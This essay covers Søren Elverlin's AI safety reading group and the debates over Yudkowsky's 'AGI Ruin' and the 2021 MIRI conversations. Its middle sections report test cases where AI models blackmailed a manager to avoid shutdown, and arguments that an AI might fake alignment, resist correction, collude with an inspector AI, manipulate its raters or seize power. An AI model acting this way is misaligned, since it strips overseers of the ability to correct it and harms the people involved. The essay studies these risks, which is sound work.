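# Søren Elverlin on Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" and the 2021–2022 MIRI conversations

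## Søren Elverlin, his reading group and the texts it discussed

Søren Elverlin is a Danish software developer and organiser in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. He hosts the AISafety.com Reading Group, which meets online to discuss one text per session. Its readings include "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which the American theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2022, and a long series of chat logs from late 2021 in which Yudkowsky argued with researchers who thought he was too pessimistic. Both are among the field's best-known statements of pessimism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people.

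In 2014 Elverlin read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of blog essays on rationality, and then "set out to verify whether AI risk was real", according to *About us*, the staff page of AISafety.com. He founded a discussion group called AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought the AISafety.com domain a year later. The site is now a directory of resources for people working on AI safety, and Elverlin is its project lead and back-end developer. It runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, and on a lot of volunteer work.

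He does not present himself as an alignment researcher. In early 2021, as he began to take seriously the idea that AGI might come sooner, he prepared to leave his programming job, but he did not feel competent to do technical work on alignment. Instead, he built a company on an idea from an essay the reading group had studied, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued for doing safety research on models that were already useful. *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (Elverlin, 2023) describes how he and three colleagues offered to automate office procedures with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, in return for data they could study.

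His theory was that language models in general could not reason strategically. In one of his cases, a customer asks whether a delivery can arrive by a certain date. It would narrowly miss the date, but the order would be very profitable, so a human operator would bend the procedure. The team could not persuade GPT-3 to do so. After GPT-4 came out, Elverlin's experiments with it indicated that he had been seeing the limits of one fairly weak model. He closed the business in April 2023, after 18 months and an investment of 420,000 kroner (about $55,000), and described his theory as "now falsified".

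### How a session runs

By January 2017 the group was meeting weekly on Skype and had already worked through a list of texts. Its reading for 1 February was a paper by Kaj Sotala on how feasible a rapid development of superintelligence would be. Elverlin published slides before each meeting and presented the text, so that people could join without having read it.

The group has kept that arrangement. According to its page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, an evening begins with small talk and introductions. The host then summarizes the text, the group discusses it and AI safety in general, and finally they decide what to read next. The summary once took about 20 minutes. By 2025, when the group announced *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327*, it took roughly half an hour, and the meetings had moved to Thursday evenings in a virtual meeting space for effective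 altruists. The group has met weekly at some times and fortnightly at others. The directory *In-person AI safety communities*, updated in March 2026, lists it as meeting every two weeks.

Authors sometimes attend the group's discussions of their texts. Stuart Armstrong presented his research agenda to the group, and other guests have included the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the mathematically minded alignment researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, who both argue against Yudkowsky in the 2021 chat logs, have also been guests, so the group has had direct contact with the less pessimistic side of that debate as well as Elverlin's summaries of it.

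### The two bodies of text

The chat logs come from a Discord server that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works, set up for debates about AGI. The conversations ran from 5 September 2021 into late November. Yudkowsky's main opponents were Richard Ngo, on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Christiano, on how fast AI will advance. Nate Soares of MIRI also took part, as did Cotra, Shah, the researcher Carl Shulman and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. MIRI began publishing the logs in November 2021 and finished on 28 February 2022, and the closing thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), invited readers to put questions to the participants. MIRI left the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw" to offer a fairly unfiltered view of the debate. As a result, the logs include pages of people talking past each other, and anyone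 who summarises the logs has to decide what the disagreement was.

Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* alone and published it on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of his earlier blogging. He explained in the preamble that he had tried several times to write a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone, and had failed. He said that readers have different reasons for thinking that people would survive, each wants their own reason addressed first, and some get angry when they have to wait. So he gave up on finding the right order and published what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

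The two texts share a vocabulary. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. This is a problem because developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, rather than by writing in a goal. A system's *inner goal*, the one it actually pursues, may therefore differ from what the training rewarded. Suppose developers want a helpful system and reward it whenever users rate its answers highly. It might come to pursue helpfulness, high ratings, or something else that went along with high ratings, and its behaviour during training could look the same in all three cases.

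A wrong inner goal in a weak system is a minor problem, because someone notices the bad behaviour and retrains the system. If the system is strong, much depends on *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The *first critical try* is the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity. If alignment has failed at that point, nobody gets to fix it and try again, whereas engineers in most other fields learn from their early failures.

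Even if a careful developer declines to build such a thing, a less careful one may build it a year later. This is why Yudkowsky talks about a *pivotal act*, a single large action, done with an AI, that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic one. According to MIRI's summary, he thinks every pivotal act that looks workable needs a powerful process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". He calls this *consequentialism*, meaning choosing actions by searching for those that bring about a given outcome. The term is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. A chess program does something similar, limited to the board, when it searches sequences of moves for those that lead to a win.

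*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. A gradual takeoff is called soft, and an abrupt one is called hard. A soft takeoff would give developers a long series of weaker systems to learn from before the first critical try, though how much they could learn from them is disputed.

### What is on record

The group posts Elverlin's presentations on its YouTube channel but does not publish the discussions that follow. StampyAI, a volunteer project, lists the channel among the sources of its *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a collection of more than 14,000 documents, each with a title, a date and the full text.

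The session with Eric Drexler shows how much the discussion missing from a half-hour YouTube summary can matter. Drexler, an engineer, had proposed that advanced AI might take the form of many specialised services rather than one general agent. He asked Elverlin not to upload a recording. Elverlin had compiled a document of questions beforehand, and when people on LessWrong asked for the answers, an attendee reconstructed some of them from memory. One question was whether tool-like AI systems would tend to turn into agents with goals of their own. By the attendee's account, Elverlin framed this as a matter of centralised and distributed processing, Drexler denied that this was the same contrast, and the two then talked about centralisation. The attendee thought they had misunderstood each other and that the original question went unanswered.

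The sessions on "AGI Ruin" and on the MIRI conversations are hard to identify by number and date. Elverlin tends to refer to his talks by number alone, as when he pointed a forum reader to "number 293". The notices for sessions 327 and 328 of the AISafety.com Reading Group name their readings, but both concern the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. This section therefore takes Elverlin's opinions from his written comments and not from the recordings. The comments are much shorter than the talks, but in them he is plainly speaking for himself, which is not always clear when someone summarises another person's article. The choice of a text is also weak evidence of his view of it, because the participants pick the next reading together.

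### Two arguments he rejected

Elverlin's treatment of two critics of *Superintelligence* gives some idea of how he argues. In that 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably take control of the future and use it for its own ends. Both critics objected, among other things, to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently, so that a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips.

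The first critic wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum as Fods12. The text is almost certainly *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* and its four sequels, from December 2018. Fods12 mainly objects that Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" for different things at different steps of his argument, and that no single meaning makes all the steps likely at once. When Bostrom says that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at designing AI, he means that it can do every kind of thinking people do. When he says that it would then improve itself exponentially, he treats intelligence as a single quantity that feeds its own growth. When he defends the orthogonality thesis, he means only skill at prediction and planning. A machine that could only predict and plan might pursue paperclips for ever. But a machine that could do everything people do could also ponder moral dilemmas and criticise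 its own desires, and Fods12 finds it "extraordinarily unlikely" that such a machine would go on thinking paperclips the only thing worth having.

A commenter under the post replied that an AI could get better at several abilities together, so runaway improvement does not require intelligence to be a single number. This seems right, but it leaves open whether runaway improvement would happen. That depends on whether gains in AI design would feed back strongly enough into further AI design, which is a factual question that a definition of intelligence cannot settle. On goals, the commenter pointed to famous intellectuals who reflected deeply on life and still wanted terrible things. This is weaker evidence, since all of them were human, but it counts against the idea that reflection reliably leads to decent aims.

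Elverlin gave the critique two sessions. Afterwards he wrote to Fods12 on the forum with links to both recordings. He said that the critique raised "many interesting points" and that he had found it worthwhile to answer it paragraph by paragraph. Few forum critics get that much attention from someone who disagrees with them. Answering every paragraph makes it hard to skip the awkward passages, but it may suit this critique less well than most. A complaint that a word changes its meaning between chapters is about how the passages fit together, and a reader can find fault with every paragraph without answering the complaint.

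Elverlin was harsher on Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In "Conversation with Ernie Davis", which the group discussed, Davis remarked that an AI with common sense would realise "there's no point in turning the world into paperclips". Elverlin described his talk on the text as his "most strident and impolite presentation yet". He called the remark fundamentally mistaken and said it was the kind of argument made by people who have not read *Superintelligence*. He admitted that this was ad hominem and that it pained him, but felt that the emperor had no clothes and somebody should say so.

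Elverlin has a case. A machine with common sense would know that people see no point in a world of paperclips, but that knowledge would not by itself give it a reason to care what people see a point in. Davis conflates the two. Elverlin also relies on the orthogonality thesis elsewhere, objecting that one step in someone's fictional scenario seemed to contradict it. Davis could have made a better argument. An AI that gets its common sense by learning from an enormous amount of human writing might also pick up something of human values, and then the two would go together in practice even though they don't have to. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can still think this is true, because it is a claim about how particular systems learn.

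The jibe about reading was also misplaced, because Davis had looked at the argument, whatever was wrong with his remark about paperclips. He had published comments on Bostrom's book in October 2014, under the title "Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence", and the forum post *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* had welcomed them as "refreshing" on a subject that deserved more intelligent criticism. Someone who replied to Elverlin's note was still sympathetic, writing that answering arguments with arguments is a good norm but that sometimes nobody can put together a solid one in five minutes.

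## "AGI Ruin": why Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone

Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for success in "AGI Ruin". He would settle for an AGI that does one hugely useful job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety, or for an AI that shares human values exactly. He claims that developers using current methods are not on course to meet even that low bar.

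He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He draws a comparison with neural networks, where researchers spent decades putting an S-shaped function called a sigmoid between the layers, which made deep networks hard to train. They eventually found that a much simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, works far better. Yudkowsky expects people to build the first dangerous AI with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

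Yudkowsky takes for granted the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay running, gather resources and stop others from interfering. So an AI with an arbitrary goal would have a motive to get people out of the way. Most of the 43 points are about why developers would end up with such an AI and be unable to stop it.

### Overwhelming power and a single try

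Yudkowsky begins with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. He sees no reason why AGI would stop at the human level either. To show what a much smarter system could do with an internet connection, he imagines it emailing DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuading someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture builds microscopic machines, which spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once. He means this as a lower bound, since something smarter than he is might find a better way.

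Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, replied later that month. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agrees that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from people, possibly in an abrupt coup. But he doesn't believe the nanotechnology story. He argues that by the time anyone has an AI capable of that, weaker AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have pushed research far ahead. He also doubts that an AI could conceal its abilities while it waited, because training constantly selects for systems that do impressive things.

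If an AI can win that decisively, people get one attempt at aligning it. Yudkowsky thinks almost all of the danger comes from this, and he expects people would work out alignment within a century if they had unlimited retries. He also thinks there is a deadline, guessing that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A careful developer can't solve this by building a weak AI, since a sponge, he remarks, is perfectly safe but doesn't stop anybody else. He therefore thinks somebody must carry out a pivotal act.

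Christiano objects that Yudkowsky conflates two claims: that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn much about it beforehand from experiments and failures. Christiano agrees with the first but not the second. Researchers have small-scale models of alignment going wrong, and they have standards for interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) that they cannot yet meet. But companies can sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to do this work. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but doesn't make the scientific problem that much harder. His objection is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky says in the same passage that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Yudkowsky doubts whether the lessons would still hold for a stronger one.

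All of this assumes that a failed try is fatal. If it only left people worse off, some of them might live to try again. Elverlin thinks such middle outcomes would not last. A forum poll listed numbered scenarios and asked which was the mildest to count as doom. He replied that scenarios 3 to 9 were not in a stable equilibrium, and asked whether anyone had a reason to give number 5 more than a negligible probability. He wrote that once people are powerless, worthless and an obstacle to whoever holds power, they "just end up dead".

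That claim needs more support than a short comment can give. An AI with only a faint interest in people might keep some of them alive if doing so took almost no resources. Unstable arrangements can also last for decades. But Yudkowsky's argument would be only slightly weaker if Elverlin were wrong here, because people who survive without any power also don't get another chance at alignment.

### From safe training to dangerous use

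A developer can't teach alignment by letting a dangerous AI act, seeing whether it kills the operators and penalising it if it does. The training has to happen while the system is too weak or too confined to do serious harm, and what it learns has to still hold once it can. Machine learning researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a *distributional shift*, and Yudkowsky thinks this one would be enormous. Training the AI to do useful work raises the same problem. If the task were to destroy every advanced computer chip in the world, his stock example, nobody could let the AI practise through a thousand failed attempts.

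Yudkowsky argues that at some level of ability, an AI becomes able to fake good behaviour to fool its programmers. Lacking better information, he guesses that this problem comes about halfway through the order in which a superintelligence's alignment problems appear. Around half of the problems would then first appear after that point, when the AI could hide them. Researchers could try to provoke these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the serious ones, reproduce them in the right form and find fixes that still work in a stronger system.

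Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can move on to the later problems, which make no difference if they fail, because then they die. This reasoning is right, but it assumes that researchers would know whether they had solved deception, and wrongly believing that they had would be about the worst mistake they could make.

Christiano's broader complaint is that nobody plans to take one big step from weak AI to strong AI. Developers keep training as ability rises, so their methods only have to keep working from one system to a slightly better one. He also expected early powerful systems to learn many small tasks with quick feedback and to combine those skills in large projects, which fairly describes how developers now train AI agents. Yudkowsky expects that a sharp gain in ability will break many safeguards at about the same time. Even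 if Christiano is right about the pace, small steps are reassuring only if somebody can tell at each step whether the system is still aligned.

### The contraception example

Yudkowsky thinks an AI could come out with the wrong inner goal even if its training conditions were perfect, and his evidence is human evolution. Natural selection in effect scores organisms only on inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they leave, including the copies their relatives pass on. This score is exact and simple, and human ancestors went through an immense amount of selection on it. If training hard on a score produced minds that pursued it, people would care above all about spreading their genes.

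Early humans had no concept of a gene. But those who liked sex and sweet food, and who loved their children, left more descendants than those who didn't, so the genes behind these traits spread. As long as sex regularly led to babies, an observer could hardly have told a desire for sex from a desire for descendants. Then people invented reliable contraception, and very many of them chose to have sex without having babies. Reading in a biology textbook what natural selection favoured doesn't change what they want.

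Yudkowsky stresses how late and suddenly human wants diverged from genetic fitness. By his rough figures, farming arrived about 40,000 years into modern humans' 50,000-year rise, and even farming did not immediately separate the two. The technology that did came far too fast for natural selection to respond. In the analogy to AI, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's numbers to improve its score. Contraception corresponds to whatever new options a very capable system discovers.

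He adds a reason to expect the same thing to happen again. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but nothing corrects a wrong goal that happens to score well on every test. Many different goals fit the same record of good behaviour, whereas there is more or less one right answer about how the world works. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". The people who rate an AI's answers also make predictable mistakes, which worsens the problem because an AI that learns exactly what earns high ratings learns to exploit those mistakes.

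Christiano accepts much of this. He agrees that training an AI to get reward doesn't generally produce an AI that wants reward, and that past a certain ability, an AI with almost any motive would behave well in training to preserve its influence. But he finds natural selection a weak analogy and prefers animal breeding, because developers can shape training on purpose. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks the breeding programme might keep working far beyond that range if the smartest of the friendly humans ran it carefully.

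Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. Human evolution, he says, is the only known case of an optimising process producing a general intelligence, and he distrusts people who would rather talk about other cases. He has a point about dog breeding, since no breeder has had to manage a dog that understood the breeding programme. But one case shows only that this kind of failure can happen, and is weak evidence of how often it would. The failure was also partial, since many people still want children and the world's population kept growing for decades after contraception became common. How reassuring a partial success would be with AI depends on how strongly the AI pursues the goals that came out wrong.

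Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares restate the case for general readers, covers the gap between what developers train for and what they get. Elverlin's reading group discussed a review of the book by the AI researcher Nina Panickssery in session 327. For the next session, Elverlin prepared a joint presentation with Petr, a participant who had written a substantial critique of the chapter, and they planned to go through it point by point. According to the notice for *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, the two had put "quite a bit of effort" into understanding each other and still disagreed about the conclusion.

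Petr is probably the Petr Kašpárek who joined Elverlin in another group's discussion of the book. According to the summary in *Discussion notes If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Kašpárek first saw alignment as an interesting problem. After spending time with the book, he thought about it less and saw more problems with the authors' arguments.

### Retraining Claude

Researchers can now test part of this on real systems. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, an AI agent at a fictional company learned from emails that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and used test scenarios to measure whether it would still blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for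 a crime.

The team first tried the obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate dropped to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it dropped to about 1%. The team then tried a small set of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the largest set of temptations with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also behaved better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

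The disappointing first attempt is roughly what Yudkowsky would have predicted, and so are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on imitation temptations. It almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The advice result doesn't fit his pessimism as well. Talking to people about *their* dilemmas in a chat changed how the model acted in its own dilemmas, when it was working alone with software tools, so part of what it learned was evidently more general than a list of forbidden acts.

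Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody has a general idea of how to put a particular inner property into a system. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they ought to behave. So good behaviour in training doesn't determine a model's values, as Yudkowsky says, but developers can influence those values, though not yet reliably. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about Claude's principles gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what the model itself thinks. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

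None of these experiments involves the shift Yudkowsky cares about most, from a system that can't overpower people to one that can. Kutasov and colleagues write that the models are not yet capable enough for a failure like blackmail to be catastrophic, and that they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models improve. Their results do weaken the idea that alignment training teaches nothing beyond its own examples.

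### Corrigibility and the coffee

A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off. If it is smart enough to see this, it has a reason to prevent it, even without any fear of death. Yudkowsky therefore calls corrigibility "anti-natural" to consequentialist reasoning. He compares training an AI to accept correction to teaching a system that has worked out arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer in training, but everything else it knows will push it towards the correct answers on unfamiliar sums. The alternative is an AI that never needs correcting because it wants exactly what people would want on reflection, but he thinks that is far too complicated to get right on a first try.

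In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, a blackmailing model has the goal of serving American interests, notes that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, and concludes that it must use the affair against Kyle. This is the coffee argument almost word for word. After training on the advice conversations, the model considered its options, including blackmail, and decided to comply. So a model at this level of ability can retain the 555 lesson, but Yudkowsky's prediction about much higher levels remains untested.

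He also cites MIRI's failure to find a formula describing an agent that would let people shut it down without actively trying to get itself shut down. Christiano says this failure isn't much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

Elverlin ran a small test on the day his group discussed Yudkowsky's "Hard problem of corrigibility". In that essay Yudkowsky asks whether an AI could reason as if it knew it was unfinished and sympathised with people's wish to correct it. He calls this *anapartistic reasoning* and suggests wording for it, which Elverlin gave to GPT-4 as a prompt. The prompt didn't seem to work. GPT-4 treated its task as finding design errors and shortcomings in itself, and when Elverlin asked how its reasoning had changed, it did not claim to be more corrigible. It did give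 a plausible derivation of the word "anapartistic".

Finding your own faults is different from letting somebody else fix them, so GPT-4 had missed the main idea. But the test is weak evidence about whether the idea is sound. A model's description of its own reasoning is a poor guide to how it would act, and so a claim to be more corrigible would have been weak evidence too. A better test would have been to offer GPT-4 a correction it had some reason to resist.

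### Checking a smarter system's work

Yudkowsky doubts that looking inside an AI for wrong goals will prevent disaster. In 2022 he wrote that nobody knew what was going on in the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that a diagram of what a network attends to doesn't reveal whether it is planning to kill anyone. If researchers train an AI until a detector for bad thoughts stops raising the alarm, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. If they instead find a plot and switch the system off, they still don't know how to build a powerful system that isn't plotting, and another company may run its own version.

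Yudkowsky thinks checking the output is no easier. If people could follow every consequence of a plan, they could probably have thought of it themselves. He also argues that a second AI assigned to check the first might collude with it. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples submits designs to an inspector AI that secretly wants paperclips. The designer could promise half the universe to any inspector that approves its designs, and two sufficiently clever systems might be able to verify such a promise by reasoning about each other's code.

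Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how hard it is to check ideas, because in nearly every field of research verifying an idea is much easier than coming up with it. This supports what may be his most hopeful point. He expects that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research, so capabilities would not simply outpace safety. Proofs and code are easier to check than to write, but alignment research is harder to check because the question is often whether a method will still work on a system that nobody has built. Christiano doesn't claim that AI assistance eliminates the problem.

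### A field without a plan

Yudkowsky ends by discussing the people who work on AI safety. Young scientists usually take on a hard problem full of optimism, fail, and become cynical veterans who can warn the next generation. He expects the first major failure with AGI to kill everyone, leaving no veterans to give that warning. He thinks most safety researchers choose problems on which they can publish a success, and that a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise. Christiano agrees that many projects avoid the key difficulties and that no existing plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. But he says so few people have tried that nobody knows how hard alignment is. He also questions Yudkowsky's sense of how science works, noting that Yudkowsky wrongly bet against the Higgs boson.

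Elverlin tells an anecdote that would support Yudkowsky's case, though he calls it "a single data point". At a party during an effective altruism conference, he met an Anthropic developer who put the probability of doom at 50% and was working on making AI more capable. When Elverlin asked about his views on safety, the developer didn't seem to have thought much about it.

The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* affected him more. He considered its presentation and proposed solutions the best available, and the hostile reviews, especially from effective altruists, slightly raised his probability of doom. According to *Discussion notes If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he concluded that communicating about AI safety is extremely difficult. Bad reviews are some evidence about whether people will act in time, but not about whether training fixes an inner goal.

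The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in his review making superintelligences "exceedingly risk averse", so that they might prefer a modest, certain reward to a gamble on taking control. Elverlin called the idea "incredibly stupid" and said that people had rejected it 20 years earlier. It does run into the contraception problem, because developers would have to get the caution into the AI's inner goal. A very cautious AI might also decide that leaving people near the off switch was the riskier option. But caution could be an easier target than the whole of human values, and even a rough version might be useful. Elverlin suggested that a follow-up to the book be more rigorous, perhaps with more mathematics, along the lines of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

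## The debate with Richard Ngo over how hard alignment is

When Ngo and Yudkowsky began their debate on 5 September 2021, they agreed that it would be very hard for people to align an AI of unlimited ability. Ngo hoped people wouldn't have to, because he expected AIs to do most of the alignment research at some point. He thought these AIs might understand the world far better than people do but have little drive to change it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to help that much would already be dangerous.

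Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything in the logs his main argument, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's doubts and would have stressed other things to somebody else. The logs are therefore only a partial guide to his pessimism, but they cover in detail whether an AI can be extremely useful without being dangerous.

### An AI that only writes plans

Yudkowsky compares useful and dangerous abilities to driving red cars and driving blue cars. A system trained to drive red cars superbly would also be able to drive blue ones, even if developers could get it to refuse. He thinks inventing powerful technology and outwitting people are about as closely related. He cites human evolution as evidence, because selection for chipping hand axes and scheming against rivals also produced a species that builds nuclear power plants.

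Ngo drew a different lesson from evolution. Human ancestors lived in a harsh environment that rewarded seeking power, and they faced very little selection for doing science. An AI trained on mathematics and scientific questions would have the opposite history, so it should be easier to build an AI with Einstein's level of skill at science than one with that level of skill at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he thought people overestimate the gap because they don't see what the two skills have in common. He admitted that he had never had much luck explaining this.

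Their disagreement is clearest in the case of an AI that writes plans for people to read and never carries them out. Ngo thought this would be safer. Yudkowsky asked where the extra safety would come from. He argued that if a superintelligence designs a molecular machine, it hardly matters whether the system sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or somebody retypes it into an email. He imagined a time machine with no mind, which outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing its operators led to more paperclips, it would output the actions that kill them. On this view, any search strong enough to find such actions is dangerous.

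Ngo then refined the example to a system that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal, and describes a plan that would work there. It reasons about consequences but isn't trying to bring anything about in the real world. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be somewhat safer if anyone could build it. But he objected that training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical problems, and that anyone could give it the real world as the hypothetical situation. Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanotechnology and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

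Nate Soares, who moderated, restated the argument using the example of a startup's business plan that almost always makes its owner rich. Wherever it came from, such a plan must include ways of dealing with competitors and setbacks. Soares compared it to a laser that refocuses in fog and finds its way around mirrors. Attempts to shut the AI down or redirect it correspond to the fog and mirrors. A powerful plan that people can still call off would therefore have to correct for every kind of interference except theirs. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy.

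The argument shows that a strong plan needs ways around obstacles, but not that it has to treat its owners as obstacles. A good route across a city has detours for closed roads, and can also include an instruction to stop if the passenger asks. Yudkowsky wouldn't call such a plan impossible, but he would say that developers won't get one by default. Soares later agreed that the problem would be mostly solved if a powerful system only produced plans for reaching a given goal corrigibly. He thought the hard part was aiming the system.

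### Is consequentialism too neat an idea?

Ngo thought Yudkowsky was trusting one big abstraction too much, as he had before. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had put great weight on AI improving its own design, but AI then became far more capable without redesigning itself. Yudkowsky replied that his idea concerned what happens after AI passes a certain level, and that something more boring had happened first. Ngo suspected that the same could happen again. He thought Yudkowsky's argument might be right about pure consequentialists but of little help in understanding the first AIs above human level, which could be as inconsistent as humans are.

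Later that month, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about what would count as evidence. The formal version of Yudkowsky's idea is expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are. An agent that doesn't do this consistently can waste resources. If it trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, it has lost an orange for nothing.

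Ngo asked for a successful prediction that the theory had made in advance, since people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know. Yudkowsky answered that the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that when a regulation stops somebody from making money, they will look for a way around it. Ngo found these predictions too shallow to support such strong conclusions about AGI.

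Ngo has the stronger argument in this exchange. Both accept that people pursue what they want, but they disagree about whether the first AIs able to do world-changing research will pursue goals coherently across every domain. The obvious predictions would hold whichever of them is right. Yudkowsky fairly pointed out that everyone has to extrapolate from only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans. But that is a reason to be less confident than Yudkowsky, who put the chance of a lucky escape below 10%.

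Ngo estimated that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. Most of that shift came from the arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate, rather than those about how minds work.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah accepted more of the theory than Ngo did but was still not convinced. In his newsletter, Shah (2022) agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that developers will build AIs that produce such plans. But he thought this reasoning was frightening only if aimed at a bad goal, and he saw a real chance that it would be aimed at a good enough one, even without much alignment work.

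When Shah and Yudkowsky debated this in November 2021, Shah said he could see why each of Yudkowsky's points meant nobody could guarantee safety, but not how they added up to near-certain death. Not knowing how to choose an AI's goal is different from knowing that the goal will be fatal. He also noticed that when he asked why the goal would be bad, he often got an account of what an AI with a bad goal would do, which assumes that the goal is bad.

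Yudkowsky first answered with an analogy to rockets. A new rocket tends to blow up even when its designers have tried hard to prevent it, because the forces are so large compared with the strength of the materials. When the designers are wrong about something, the rocket doesn't usually do better than they expected. He thinks ignorance about a powerful AI is similarly more likely to make the outcome worse than better.

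This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unknown factor is as likely to help as to hurt. But it assumes that AI is like a rocket in the relevant way. Shah had reason to doubt that, because an AGI would already have learned human concepts from its earlier training, and human feedback might only have to connect its behaviour to them. Kutasov and colleagues changed Claude's conduct with advice about other people's dilemmas, which fits this suggestion fairly well at the present level of ability.

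In February 2022 Yudkowsky returned to the question, unhappy that the logs would otherwise end without an answer. He gave two reasons to expect a bad goal: the contraception argument about inner goals, and the problem of mistaken human ratings, which remains even if training works perfectly. An AI that learned precisely what produces the ratings would find that it could get higher ones by manipulating the raters or taking control of the signal, so an AI that pursued the ratings with complete accuracy would be fatal.

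The second reason is more troubling, because better training on the same ratings doesn't help. Together the two reasons answer the charge of circularity. They make some error in the goal likely, but it remains open how large an error would be fatal, and Shah mostly objected to the confidence.

It is unclear whose side Elverlin took on any of this, or which points he thought Yudkowsky had left unanswered. His forum comments on the subject are mainly about what people should do. His reliance elsewhere on the orthogonality thesis doesn't show which side he took either, because the thesis leaves open which goals training would produce.

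### Theorems and false tips

In September 2021, Ngo wrote that he expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still being much less general than people thought such work required. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the mathematics than one might think. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended, but not so fine with an AI designing nanomachinery.

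The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, and AI has solved other famous open problems in mathematics. This was a success for Ngo, since he forecast it and Yudkowsky only allowed for it. But Yudkowsky had explained why mathematics might be a special case. A computer can check a formal proof, so nobody has to understand it. In science, people have to judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to test them. He thought each of these brought an AI closer to the dangerous kind of thinking.

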